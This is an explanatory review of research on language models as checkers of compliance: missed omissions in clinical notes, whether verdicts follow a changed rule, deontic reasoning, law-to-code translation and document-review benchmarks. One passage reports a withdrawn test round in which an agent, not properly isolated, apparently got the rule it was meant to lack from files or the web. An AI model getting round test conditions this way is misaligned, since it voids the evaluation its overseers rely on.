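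The researchers also separated the effect of the list from the effect of judging each fact. When they gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A version of the pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for roughly a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest, although the 0.634 figure comes from a single run. People who paste a checklist into a prompt and ask whether a document complies are probably getting only part of the benefit.

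### More reasoning and a different model

The eight simple judges answered without reasoning because Fox and colleagues wanted to match the budgets of evaluations in the field. Reasoning helped some of them. It raised one plain judge's score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670, about half the distance to the pipeline's 0.786, but a judge with a carefully handwritten prompt hardly improved, going from 0.635 to 0.649. Even with both reasoning and the pipeline's list of facts, the plain judge reached only 0.699. Reasoning also improved the detection of commissions, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not close, though this comparison rests on only 20 commission pairs.

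The main results all come from one GPT model. When the researchers ran two of the eight designs on a Gemini model, the gap remained, with scores of 0.951 and 0.961 on commissions and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. But the better design was useful on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with omissions and 2% of sound ones. If it flagged every note that scored below a perfect 10, it caught 44.9% of omissions with 9.6% false alarms. Neither list-then-check method caught as many on the GPT model.

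The researchers warn that this threshold may not work on other notes. The same is true of the single-prompt method's threshold, which they also chose after seeing the scores. They also could not switch off the Gemini model's reasoning completely, so they cannot say how much of its advantage came from reasoning. Separate verdicts still improved the model's ranking of pairs, from 0.668 to about 0.8. The study gives good evidence that listing the facts helps, but weaker evidence that a judge is useless without the list.

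The researchers build commercial evaluation tools at a company called Composo, and they designed the pipeline themselves. A physician who co-wrote the paper reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed. Without knowing which verdict came from which, the physician sided with the pipeline every time. However, the team published its data and prompts, and reported that a much cheaper method catches more omissions than the pipeline does.

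The results were also less clear on 261 real notes from three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found no errors, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those flags may be correct, because the audit could have missed omissions. Anyone adopting either method would still have to set a new threshold using their own notes.

### A fact that survives somewhere else

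Both methods fail when the main statement of a fact is gone but the note repeats the fact elsewhere. For example, the examination section might no longer record a tender abdomen that the doctor's assessment at the end still mentions. The main test had 57 such omissions. The pipeline caught none, and the single prompt caught four, or 7%, which is about the same as its false-alarm rate.

The judges are wrong to pass these notes if the standard requires the examination section to record the finding, but not if the finding can appear anywhere in the note. Fox and colleagues found that in 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind across the whole collection, the surviving statement was under a different heading. They propose checking each section separately, which would suit a standard that says where information must go, but they have not tested this.

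### How many flags are right

A detection rate doesn't show how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on how common omissions are. Suppose 200 notes in 1,000 have an omission, and a clinic uses the single prompt, with its 36.9% detection and 6.2% false alarms:

- correct flags: 0.369 × 200 = 73.8
- false alarms: 0.062 × 800 = 49.6
- share of flags that are correct: 73.8 ÷ 123.4 ≈ 60%

About 74 of the 123 flags are right. The method misses the other 126 notes with omissions, which leaves an unflagged note with a 14% chance of having one. That chance was 20% before the check, so the absence of a flag is only mildly reassuring.

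If only 50 notes in 1,000 had an omission, about 18 of 77 flags would be right, or 24%. With 200 defective notes, the pipeline's lower rates would give 49 correct flags out of 71, or 69%. A clinic with little time for rereading might therefore prefer the pipeline, although it would miss 151 of the 200 defective notes.

### Human reviewers

People miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues collected published figures on human reviewers but did not test any themselves. In one study, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions. In another, clinicians who had the source document beside them caught 50.4%. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports, an easier task, caught between 42% and 92%, with an average of 61.8%.

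The physicians who reviewed messages caught factual errors and omissions at about the same rate. Fox and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap between the two detection rates is characteristic of machine judges. The comparison with models is loose, because this is only one study, on a different task, and the figures don't include false-alarm rates. A safer conclusion is that human reviewers can miss omissions too, and that nobody has yet measured people and models on the same notes.

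### What a perfect judge cannot certify

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that even an ideal judge would face part of this problem. Suppose an auditor receives the hosting company's list of customers who lost service, and can consult an engineer who always knows whether a given customer did. The auditor can catch a customer wrongly included on the list by asking the engineer about that customer, but if the list leaves out a bakery, the auditor has to think of the bakery before asking about it.

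The proof compares two possible situations that differ only in whether the bakery lost service. Until the auditor names the bakery, the engineer gives the same answers in both. The auditor therefore cannot tell them apart or certify that the list is complete, no matter how many of the other answers are correct.

The argument applies only if the auditor cannot ask about every customer who is not on the list and does not know how many customers should be on it. With the company's full customer register, the auditor could check everyone. An auditor who knew that 412 customers lost service and saw 411 on the list would know that somebody was missing, but not who. Chen and colleagues also point out that an auditor may happen to think of the bakery. Under their argument, an auditor may notice particular gaps but cannot certify that the list is complete.

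This logical point applies to people as much as to models, so it cannot explain why models might be worse at finding omissions. Chen and colleagues tested models by planting errors in 240 answer keys, each a list of words with a given meaning, and asking the models to correct them. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters caught 86% of the added wrong words but 15% of the removed correct words. A version about five times larger also caught 86% of the wrong words and found 37.5% of the missing words, but it suggested more than five unneeded words per key that was already complete.

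They conclude that reviewing a list tends to make it more accurate but not more complete. Each round removes wrong entries, which are visible on the list, but does not add the missing ones. This matters for model-written rubrics, especially when developers use them as rewards in training.

### When a checklist supplies the names

The argument does not apply to a check against a closed list of requirements. The hosting company's policy has five requirements, so a perfect judge can determine whether the report covers them all by checking each one. One requirement is that the report state how many customers lost service, and checking it will reveal the gap. This works for any number of requirements, as long as they are all written down.

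The same problem arises when a requirement refers to an open-ended set. "List the lost data" names a category but not the files in it, so someone with only the policy and the report can confirm that a list exists but can't tell whether it is complete. Checking that requires an inventory of what was on the servers. A rule to "disclose all known risks" is even harder to check, because there may be no inventory of risks. The problem also arises when a model extracts the checklist from a long law, since the model may leave out a requirement and a reviewer may not think of it.

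A model may also overlook a missing item when that item appears elsewhere in the prompt. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 fifteen words, a simple rule such as "contains a double letter", and a list of the words that supposedly fitted it. The model could find any missing word by checking the fifteen one at a time. It caught 94.3% of wrongly included words and 63.6% of missing ones, but it also suggested additions to 54.4% of the lists that were already correct. After subtracting false alarms of each kind, its detection rate was 0.30 for wrong words and 0.09 for missing ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

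For rules this clear, there are reliable ways to do that. When GPT-5.1 produced such lists itself, switching on reasoning raised its F1 from 0.673 to 0.976. A small Qwen model scored 0.259 when it listed the words itself and 0.999 when it wrote the rule as a short program for the computer to run. A program like that can't decide whether a report explains the cause of an outage, but a checker can still ask about each requirement separately and give a verdict on each.

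Clinical notes fall between a closed checklist and an open-ended set. No official list specifies what a particular consultation should have produced, but the transcript limits the possibilities, and the pipeline turns it into a list of about 39 facts. In a test on consultations whose facts people had already listed, the extraction step recovered 646 of 650. But if it misses an allergy, no later step checks for it, and the pipeline can pass a note that omits it.

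## Applying the rule as written

A checker with a complete list of requirements and every relevant passage can still judge from a general impression. A housing officer who has read hundreds of leases may feel that 12 hours' notice is too short and fail the lease without opening the housing code. If the code happens to require 24 hours, the verdict is right, so it doesn't reveal that the officer never used the code.

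Language models have similar impressions when they check a text, because their training text contains so many laws, policies and marked essays. The changed-rule test alters the standard but not the text, which can show whether the verdict comes from the standard or the impression. If the code's 24 hours becomes ten, the lease with twelve hours' notice should pass. The new rule has to require a different verdict. If 24 hours became 36, the lease would still be in breach, so "fails" would be correct whether the model had applied the new rule or relied on its impression.

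### Adding a rubric

In an early study, *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) varied how much of the standard they gave LLM judges. The judges scored texts that people had already scored, on 34 criteria such as fluency and logical correctness. Some prompts asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5, some named the criterion, and some gave a full rubric describing what earned each score. The researchers measured agreement with people by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

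GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge, reached 0.414 with the general request, 0.468 with the name of the criterion and 0.469 with the full rubric, so spelling out the rubric added 0.001. It raised the much smaller Llama 3 8B from 0.294 to 0.352 but lowered Phi-3 Medium from 0.367 to 0.334.

The researchers also tried perplexity, a measure that involves no instructions. A text has low perplexity when the model would have predicted most of its words. On criteria about the writing itself, perplexity matched people's scores better than prompted judges did, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44. On step-by-step reasoning problems, it did much worse than judges with the full rubric, at 0.159 against 0.392.

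These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't show that the judges ignored the rubrics. People and models probably share an idea of what fluent writing is, so a rubric that spells it out adds little. Full rubrics helped most on criteria such as whether a story is surprising, where people's ideas differ more. To tell whether a judge ignores a rubric or already shares its standard, a test needs a rule that contradicts the judge's impression, or no rule at all.

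### Deleting, swapping and reversing the rule

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, ran the changed-rule test on nearly 4,000 cases from 20 areas, including data protection, finance and platform policy. A model received a case and a rule and judged whether the case complied. The researchers then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another area, or reversed its duties by turning "must" into "must not". The table gives the share of verdicts that changed.

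| Model | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Duties reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The four general-purpose models answered correctly about 90% to 92% of the time with the real rule, and deleting the rule changed their accuracy by less than four points. Llama Guard is a safety filter built around 14 fixed categories of harmful content, and the researchers put the rule where a category would normally go. Llama Guard answered "compliant" almost every time and scored 51%, probably because it wasn't built for this task.

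A model may reasonably give the same verdict after a rule is deleted, since anyone who knows some data protection law can tell without reading the article that a clinic may not sell patient records without consent. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the case descriptions may also reveal the answer. An unchanged verdict is harder to excuse when the rule is reversed, because a company that encrypts passwords should fail a rule that forbids encrypting them. But the verdict should change only where the reversed duty decides the case, and the researchers did not work out which verdict each altered rule required. They also cut every rule to its first 300 characters, which may have removed the deciding clause before the test began.

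Sadhu and colleagues then picked out the cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it, between 94 and 187 for each general-purpose model. On these cases, swapping in an unrelated rule changed the verdict 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. They conclude that models follow the rule closely when the case alone doesn't settle the answer. However, the selection explains much of this result, because each of these verdicts had already changed when the right rule was removed, and swapping in another rule also removes it. After the researchers adjusted for each model's general leaning towards one answer, the rate of changed verdicts was significantly above chance for only one of the four models.

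The low rates also depend on the material. Llama 3.3 70B changed about 8% of its verdicts on the main cases but 32% on another dataset, which pairs contract excerpts with claims about them. Asking models to quote the relevant clause before answering did not significantly improve any of them, and it lowered Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points on the cases where the researchers most hoped it would help. Developers have instead tried training models on policies that change from one example to the next, or on artificial worlds with invented rules.

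All five models date from 2024, but newer ones can also reach the right answer without the right rule. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes a test of whether Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized in a given year, which depends partly on a revenue ceiling. Without the text of the law, a model stated the correct ceiling in 60% of 90 cases but agreed with the reference rule in 86%. Many companies are presumably so far from the ceiling that a wrong ceiling still gives the right answer.

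In an earlier round, which the researchers withdrew, the model stated the correct ceiling every time. It was running in a program that could read files and search the web, and the researchers had not yet isolated it properly. Anyone who tests an agent without the rule has to make sure the agent can't look it up.

### Following the formula, ignoring it and bending the inputs

When a verdict doesn't follow the rule, the model's working can show where the two parted. Chen, in *Entropy Jurisprudence*, had six models judge harmful acts with an explicit formula:

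*E* = *H* × *R*

Across 720 trials on four borderline cases, Chen found that some models followed the formula, some ignored it, and some changed the numbers that went into it.

Suppose *H* rates the damage from 0 to 10, *R* rates how hard it is to undo from 0 to 2, and the verdict is "guilty" if their product, *E*, is above 5. A gardener cuts down a neighbour's hedge by mistake. *H* is 6, but the hedge will grow back, so *R* is 0.5. *E* is therefore 6 × 0.5 = 3, and the verdict is "not guilty".

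A model that follows the rule reports 3 and acquits. One that ignores it convicts whatever the numbers are, and Chen found that Gemma 3 answered "guilty" in 97.5% of trials. Llama 3 produced input values far outside the range it was supposed to use. In the hedge case, that would be like setting *R* to 4, which gives 24 and a conviction. A reader who checks only the multiplication would find no error.

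All six models scored 50% on outcomes alone. A model that always convicts would get the same score on any test where half the defendants are guilty.

A further 2,400 trials complicated these results. When *R* should have been 1.0, the middle of the scale, Qwen3 chose that value only 20.3% of the time, although it had been the model that followed the formula reliably. Gemma 3 chose it 71.2% of the time. Choosing an input and basing the verdict on it are evidently separate abilities. Rewording the prompt changed how often a model carried out the rule by as much as 72.5 percentage points. Llama 3 carried it out in 82.5% of trials when it had to answer in numbered steps, and in 22.5% when the prompt asked for free step-by-step reasoning. Because the wording has such a large effect, each pattern describes a model under a particular prompt, and four cases are too few to show how common the patterns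 are.

### Obligation, permission, exception and priority

Real standards contain rules that affect one another. Suppose the web-hosting company adds four rules about its outage reports:

1. The report must name whoever caused the outage.
2. The report must not name a customer.
3. The report may name a customer who has agreed in writing.
4. If rules 1 and 2 conflict, rule 2 prevails.

Rule 1 is an obligation. Rule 2 is a prohibition, which is an obligation not to do something. Rule 3 is a permission that makes an exception to rule 2 in certain cases. Rule 4 sets a priority between two rules that both apply.

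Suppose a bakery's faulty software crashes the servers. Rule 1 requires the company to name the bakery and rule 2 forbids it, so under rule 4 the report must leave the name out. If the bakery agrees in writing, rule 3 lifts the prohibition. Rules 1 and 2 then no longer conflict, so rule 4 doesn't apply and the report must include the name, even though rule 3 says only "may". Reversing rule 4 would also make the name mandatory, even without consent. A model could restate all four rules correctly and miss both results.

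Many standards have no equivalent of rule 4. Lawyers then usually prefer the more specific rule, the more recent one or the one from the higher authority, and these preferences can conflict.

Ozeki and colleagues at Keio University tested language models on inferences about obligation and permission. Without examples, GPT-4o was right 84.2% of the time, Phi-4 82.5%, GPT-4o mini 81.4%, Llama 3.3 70B 78.8% and Llama 3.1 8B 70.3%. When the prompt included one worked example of each inference pattern, GPT-4o reached 97.0%.

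GPT-4o accepted the step from "must" to "may" in only 57% of problems, although it accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory" every time. The wording of the problems explains some of this gap. One asks whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health", and a careful English speaker could well answer no, because "choose" suggests that refusing is an option.

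The effect of content matters more for compliance. GPT-4o was right on 94% of problems that agreed with common sense, but on only 72% of those that contradicted it, such as problems starting from "It is not obligatory to care for your children". It scored 87% on problems with made-up words. The three kinds of problem used the same logical forms, so common sense seems to have interfered with the model's reasoning. The effect isn't universal, since Phi-4 did best on the problems that contradicted common sense. Where it occurs, it would do the most harm to checks against unusual requirements, which can't be guessed from common sense.

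GPT-4o also did relatively badly on a fallacy that is easy to commit when reasoning about exemptions. If all first-year students must submit a paper and Bob isn't a first-year student, it doesn't follow that Bob need not submit one, because another rule may require him to.

### Tax, baggage, immigration and housing rules

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real rules, with 6,232 tasks on United States federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The prompt contains the rules, the facts and a question, such as how much tax somebody owes. The model either answers directly or writes a program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and a solver derives what follows from them.

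The table covers the hardest tasks. In each pair of figures, the first is for direct answers and the second is for Prolog programs that models wrote after seeing examples. The tax and baggage columns give the percentage of amounts that were correct. The other two columns give macro-F1 out of 100, which averages the F1 scores for the two possible answers and so penalises a model that always gives the same answer.

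| Model | Tax owed | Baggage fees | Immigration appeals | Housing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9 / 33.1 | 28.4 / 52.3 | 71.5 / 61.4 | 18.4 / 46.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7 / 17.1 | 29.9 / 77.9 | 58.3 / 37.6 | 17.4 / 41.1 |
| o3 | 33.5 / 15.2 | 37.8 / 90.8 | 52.6 / 49.4 | 20.8 / 43.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.8 / 23.7 | 6.7 / 41.5 | 50.9 / 53.0 | 20.2 / 46.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 / 21.6 | 6.2 / 85.8 | 7.2 / 63.1 | 32.1 / 42.9 |
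| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 / 2.7 | 18.1 / 28.4 | 45.9 / 31.8 | 30.2 / 43.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 8.4 / 9.3 | 0.9 / 42.6 | 51.8 / 38.2 | 24.9 / 37.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32.1 / 0.7 | 12.8 / 22.9 | 53.1 / 24.4 | 25.7 / 38.6 |

Writing a program helped every model on baggage fees and housing, but made most of them worse on tax and immigration. The best tax result was 44.4%, from o3 writing programs without examples. Since the hard tax set has only 35 questions, most of its scores could be off by ten points or more. The researchers also chose these tasks for their difficulty. Random guessing would score around 50 on balanced yes-or-no questions, so scores near 20 when models answered housing questions directly suggest that the set is full of questions models tend to get wrong. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how models do on ordinary questions.

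Models can do better when they look up the rules as they work. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, put the rules in a file and let models search it and run calculations. GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% on the hard tax questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%, while the smaller Qwen3.5 35B fell from 34% to 11%. The researchers counted any attempt that ran past ten minutes as wrong, so slowness may explain some of the weaker models' drop in scores. They also ran the GPT models with reasoning switched off. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of what the best models can do now.

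### Turning a law into code

In Prolog, the result of the bakery example could look like this:

`must_name(X) :- caused_outage(X), agreed(X).`

The line means that the report must name customer X if X caused the outage and agreed. Given the same facts, the solver reaches the same conclusion every time. A reviewer can read the rule and correct it. A program that doesn't run fails visibly, while a wrong answer in fluent prose may go unnoticed. The program also passes the changed-rule test automatically, because editing the rule changes the result wherever it should.

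In *Code-as-Auditor*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) built a system that translates a whole law this way. GPT-5 turns each provision into code with a condition for when it applies, a condition for complying with it, and an effect on other provisions, which is how the code handles exceptions. In South Korea's data protection law, for example, Article 15(1) requires consent for using personal data, and the code for Article 15(3) can switch that requirement off. GPT-5 also scores its own code and revises it, up to ten times.

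A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, then reads the case and supplies the facts the code needs by answering a checklist of questions about who acted, what they did, when and where. In one case, an agency outsourced work on facial images in June 2020 and published the details on its website in October 2021. The law requires that people can check such details at any time. A model that judged the case directly concluded that the agency had complied, because it had published the details. One checklist question was whether the agency had disclosed them in June 2020. The answer was no, so the code reported a violation.

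On cases from the Korean regulator, the system scored an F1 of 55.3 at identifying which articles an organisation had broken. The next best method of translating the law scored 43.0, and Qwen judging directly scored 29.4. Qwen found more of the real violations than the full system did (87.5% against 80.0%), but based on these scores, only about 18% of the violations it reported were real, compared with about 42% for the full system. The translation mainly reduced false alarms.

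The system's advantage over a strong model is smaller. It scored 92.0% on questions about telemarketing rules, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5 alone, and 82.7% on tax questions, compared with 78.8%. The Korean cases were also easier to read than raw files would be, because GPT-5 had summarised them from finished decisions in which the regulator had already picked out the relevant facts.

### No evidence and conflicting evidence

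Prolog normally treats anything it can't prove as false, so if nobody has recorded whether the bakery agreed, the program behaves as if the bakery had refused. Code-as-Auditor adds a third answer, "None", for facts that the case doesn't mention, and it doesn't report a violation based on a "None". Kim and colleagues point out that "None" can mean either that the record omits the fact or that the model overlooked it. Whether a question has an answer also depends on its wording. If an outage report doesn't give the number of customers who lost service, "How many customers lost service?" has no answer, but "Does the report state how many?" can be answered "no".

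Yang, Wu and Ji (2026), in *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning*, also separate missing evidence from conflicting evidence. ASP stands for answer set programming, which is related to Prolog. Their format, MONIR, stores evidence for a fact separately from evidence against it, so a fact can have evidence for it, against it, both or neither.

The hosting company's policy requires it to explain the cause of an outage, unless that would expose an unrepaired security flaw. If the report leaves the cause out, the verdict depends on what is known about the flaw. Applying MONIR's definitions to this one requirement gives these results:

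| Evidence that the flaw is still unrepaired | Verdict |
|---|---|
| For only | Compliant |
| Against only | Noncompliant |
| None | Noncompliant and undetermined |
| Both for and against | Conflicted |

If there is no evidence about the exception, the duty applies and the report breaches it. MONIR adds "undetermined" because evidence for the exception could still be found. If the evidence conflicts, the support for the exception is enough to remove the duty, but a reviewer can see the conflict from the label. A strict regulator might prefer the duty to apply until the company proves the exception.

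MONIR treats conflicts between rules the same way. If one rule requires what another forbids, MONIR reports the conflict without choosing which rule takes priority. Someone encoding rule 4 from the bakery example would have to write it as an exemption from rule 1 that applies whenever rule 2 is in force.

Yang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of evidence, the calculation always gives a single result and stays manageable as the rules grow. When evidence is missing, checking whether any way of filling the gaps would reveal a violation can become impractically slow. They provide definitions and proofs but don't test accuracy, including how often a model makes mistakes when converting a standard into MONIR.

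### Errors in rules, facts and vague terms

A program applies its rules exactly, but a model still has to choose the rules, translate them and read the facts. For *DeonticBench*, Dou and colleagues compared the models' programs with correct ones on hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. On tax, the largest group of errors, between 42% and 52%, came from getting facts wrong, such as somebody's filing status. On baggage fees, at least 75% were errors of calculation, which can occur even though a solver's arithmetic is reliable, for example when the formula it is given counts the bags incorrectly.

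Checking the code doesn't reliably catch a bad translation either. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their system checks whether the code is well formed, which doesn't guarantee that it matches the meaning of the law. More checking can also make results worse. When they raised the number of rounds from ten to fourteen, F1 on the Korean cases fell by 16.3 points.

Vague terms also stay vague when a rule is translated into code. The hosting company's policy requires "an action that will prevent a recurrence", and a programmer can turn this into a yes-or-no variable called `prevents_recurrence`. Somebody still has to decide whether reviewing procedures counts, and the program then treats their answer as certain. In another of Kim and colleagues' cases, an organisation had to tell people about a data leak "without delay". It told them shortly after receiving the results of an investigation,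 but the police had reported the leak four months earlier. The system correctly measured the delay from the police report. Four months is clearly too long, but somebody would have to choose a limit before the code could decide a case of four days.

The model's prior impression can still affect the result through these decisions. If its impression is that the company is careless, it can answer no to `prevents_recurrence`, much as Llama 3 could reach a conviction by raising *R*, and the program will then apply the rule correctly to a biased input. A tester can check for this with a variation on the changed-rule test. Lowering the threshold for guilt in the hedge case from 5 to 2 should change the verdict, because 3 is above the new threshold, but *R* should stay at 0.5. If the model's rating of the damage changes with the threshold, the model is adjusting the rating to fit a verdict.

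## How well models review whole documents

A reviewer usually receives a whole document without being told how many defects it has, if any, or where they are. To test models on this task, researchers either plant errors in documents and count how many the model finds, or compare the model's verdicts with those of experts. Planting errors provides a definite answer key, but only for the errors somebody thought to plant. Experts can judge any document, though they often disagree.

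### Chinese national standards with planted errors

China has more than 40,000 national standards in force, and each has to follow a separate standard on how to write them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, planted 7,306 errors in 488 of these documents, about 15 in each. The errors are of 25 types in five groups. In their test, GB/T-Bench, a model has to find the errors and name the section, group and type of each.

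The table gives the share that three of the strongest models found in each group.

| Group | Example of a planted error | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | A heading numbered "Chapter 1" instead of "1" | 75.8% | 71.9% | 65.1% |
| Scope | Requirements for a product that the scope section doesn't mention | 76.0% | 81.8% | 70.9% |
| Strength of wording | "Should" in a mandatory requirement, which needs "shall" | 41.5% | 41.7% | 41.6% |
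| References | A cited standard missing from the reference list | 34.1% | 43.9% | 42.9% |
| Terms | A technical term with no definition | 22.9% | 19.1% | 24.8% |

Errors in terms and references are hard to find because the reviewer has to compare a list with every page of the document, looking for defined terms that never appear in the text and terms that appear without a definition. Errors in strength of wording, such as "should" in place of "shall", are hard to find because the sentence still reads normally. The reviewer has to work out from the content that the requirement was meant to be mandatory.

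A model gets no credit if it finds the right section but names the wrong type of error. All six models that Wang and colleagues examined more closely located more errors than they classified correctly, so the figures understate how often a model would point a human editor to the right place.

### What the combined score measures

Wang and colleagues combine coverage and false alarms in a score called CMCS. For one document, it is

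*score* = *r* × e^(*r* − 1) × (1 − 0.15 × *F*/(*F* + 100))

where *r* is the share of planted errors found and *F* is the number of extra findings that match no planted error. Suppose a model finds 8 of 15 errors and reports 20 extra items. Then *r* is 0.533, and the score is 0.533 × 0.627 × 0.975 ≈ 0.326.

That is close to the best model's average. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.328, while a group of two experts and three trained graduate students scored 0.664. The middle term penalises missed errors a second time, which makes the gap look wider. GPT-5.6 Sol found 52% of the errors and the group found 83%, so the model found almost two-thirds as many but scored about half as high.

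The human reviewers also worked on a separate sample of documents. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the two newest models tested, may also have had a smaller sample, because the published shares of documents on which they reached each target all correspond to whole numbers of documents out of 46. GPT-5.5 scored 0.319, so the ranking of the top models means little. Developers have released stronger models since the test came out in August 2026.

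False alarms hardly affect the score. A hundred of them lower it by 7.5%, and they can never lower it by more than 15%.

### Many passes over the same document

The same researchers built GB/T-Reviewer, which raises the scores without retraining any model. It splits a document into numbered sections and then runs several kinds of review:

- One pass looks for every kind of error in the whole document.
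- Five specialist passes each cover one group of errors.
- Further passes search for particular error types that are easy to miss.
- Simple programs check things like section numbers, references and words such as "shall".

A final step removes duplicates and merges the findings. With GPT-5.5, the system scored 0.509, and the share of planted errors found rose from 51% to 73%. All 14 models improved with the system. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much weaker model, rose from 0.191 to 0.362, higher than any model scored without the system.

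The improvement probably came with many more false alarms. A reviewer that found 73% of the errors in every document and reported nothing else would score about 0.56. By the formula, a score of 0.509 implies an average of at least 145 extra findings per document, or nearly ten for each planted error. The human reviewers' figures imply at least 55 per document. Some of these findings could be real defects in the original standards, but an editor would have to read them all to know which.

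Fox and colleagues' work on clinical notes showed that checking items separately helps, and the results for GB/T-Reviewer partly support this. Its score with GPT-5.5 fell to about 0.44 without the specialist passes. Removing the whole-document pass instead lowered the score to about 0.22, which is worse than asking GPT-5.5 once. Wang and colleagues conclude that the specialists need an overall view of the document.

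### Invented documents and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how their high-risk AI systems, such as those that score credit or screen job applicants, comply with the law. Companies rarely publish these documents, so *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write 120 fictional excerpts. The model described an imaginary AI system, planned whether and how the system would breach one article of the Act, and wrote part of the system's technical documentation to match that plan.

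Six people with legal training rated the excerpts from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), with three people rating each excerpt. Ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, then rated the same excerpts with the relevant article in the prompt. Marino and colleagues compared each model with the median human rating, using a form of Cohen's kappa that treats near misses as partial agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.863 and was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. GPT-5 reached 0.849, and o3 mini was lowest at 0.624.

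The legal experts agreed less well among themselves, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651 (another measure on which 1 is perfect). One excerpt about credit scoring received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Two of the six experts leaned strongly in opposite directions, and excluding them raised alpha to 0.786. Taking the median smooths out such differences, so a model can agree with the median better than the experts agree with each other without being a better judge of the law.

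Some models were too lenient. o3 mini rated 54.2% of excerpts above the median and 1.7% below it. GPT-4o also tended to answer "complies". Asking it to be harsh and critical reduced this tendency but made its ratings worse on every other measure. Five of the ten models, however, were slightly stricter than the experts on average.

### What artificial documents can show

Invented documents let researchers choose the mix of good and bad cases, publish everything and avoid texts that a model may have seen in training. Experts gave the invented excerpts in AIReg-Bench a median plausibility rating of 4 out of 5. A high score on AIReg-Bench is good evidence that a model can compare a short account of a system with a given legal article and reach roughly the verdict a lawyer would.

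It is much weaker evidence about real compliance work. Every excerpt concerns one article, and the prompt supplies that article, so the model never has to find the applicable rules or search hundreds of pages. A language model also wrote the breaches, following a plan. Simpler prompts produced obvious and superficial breaches, and the final versions may still be tidier than the gaps a company leaves by accident. Real assessors also interview staff and ask for more documents. The courts had not yet interpreted the Act, so the answer key reflects only a few people's opinions in September 2025.

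Tests that plant errors in real documents have some of the same limits. Fox and colleagues tested an ordinary judge on telling sound clinical notes from notes with false statements. It scored 0.939 when the researchers had constructed the errors and 0.827 on a set of errors curated by physicians. Their pipeline also found an average of two missing facts in each real note, compared with 1.1 in each test note. Nobody knows how well the judges work when several defects occur together.

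### Medical trial reports

CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments at random. The 2010 version has 37 points, such as how the researchers chose the number of patients. The list is fixed and public, so it is well suited for a model to check reports against.

*Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) gave models a whole article and one reporting point at a time, and asked them to answer "met" or "not met". On 50 trials that people had annotated, GPT-4 was right 84% of the time (F1 0.89), and the cheaper GPT-4o mini was right 81% of the time (F1 0.86).

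These scores are less impressive than they look. The published figures imply that about three-quarters of the points were met, so a program that always answered "met" would be right about 75% of the time and have an F1 of 0.86. That program would never find an unreported point, though, whereas the same figures imply that GPT-4o mini found about nine in ten. The model's weakness was marking reported points as missing. It did this for 23% of them, so roughly four in ten of its "not met" verdicts were wrong.

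The researchers then ran GPT-4o mini on 21,041 trials and kept only the 91% of verdicts that it labelled "high confidence". In the annotated trials, high-confidence verdicts were right 92% of the time. Average compliance rose from 27% for trials published before 1990 to 57% for those published after 2010. Reading so many articles by hand would be impractical, and errors that are consistent over time matter less for a trend than for a verdict on one paper.

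Srinivasan and colleagues dropped four points that caused too much trouble. One asks why a trial ended early. When a trial had run to its planned end, this point did not apply, but the model often answered "not met". The researchers suggest asking first whether the event happened and, only if it did, whether the article reports it.

The same confusion may explain part of a later disagreement between models. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026), three models scored the same 20 trials on all 37 points. ChatGPT-4o gave an average of 80.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.7%. If a journal required 90%, ChatGPT-4o would pass five of the trials and the other two models would pass none. On individual points, agreement (kappa) between pairs of models ranged from 0.31 to 0.49.

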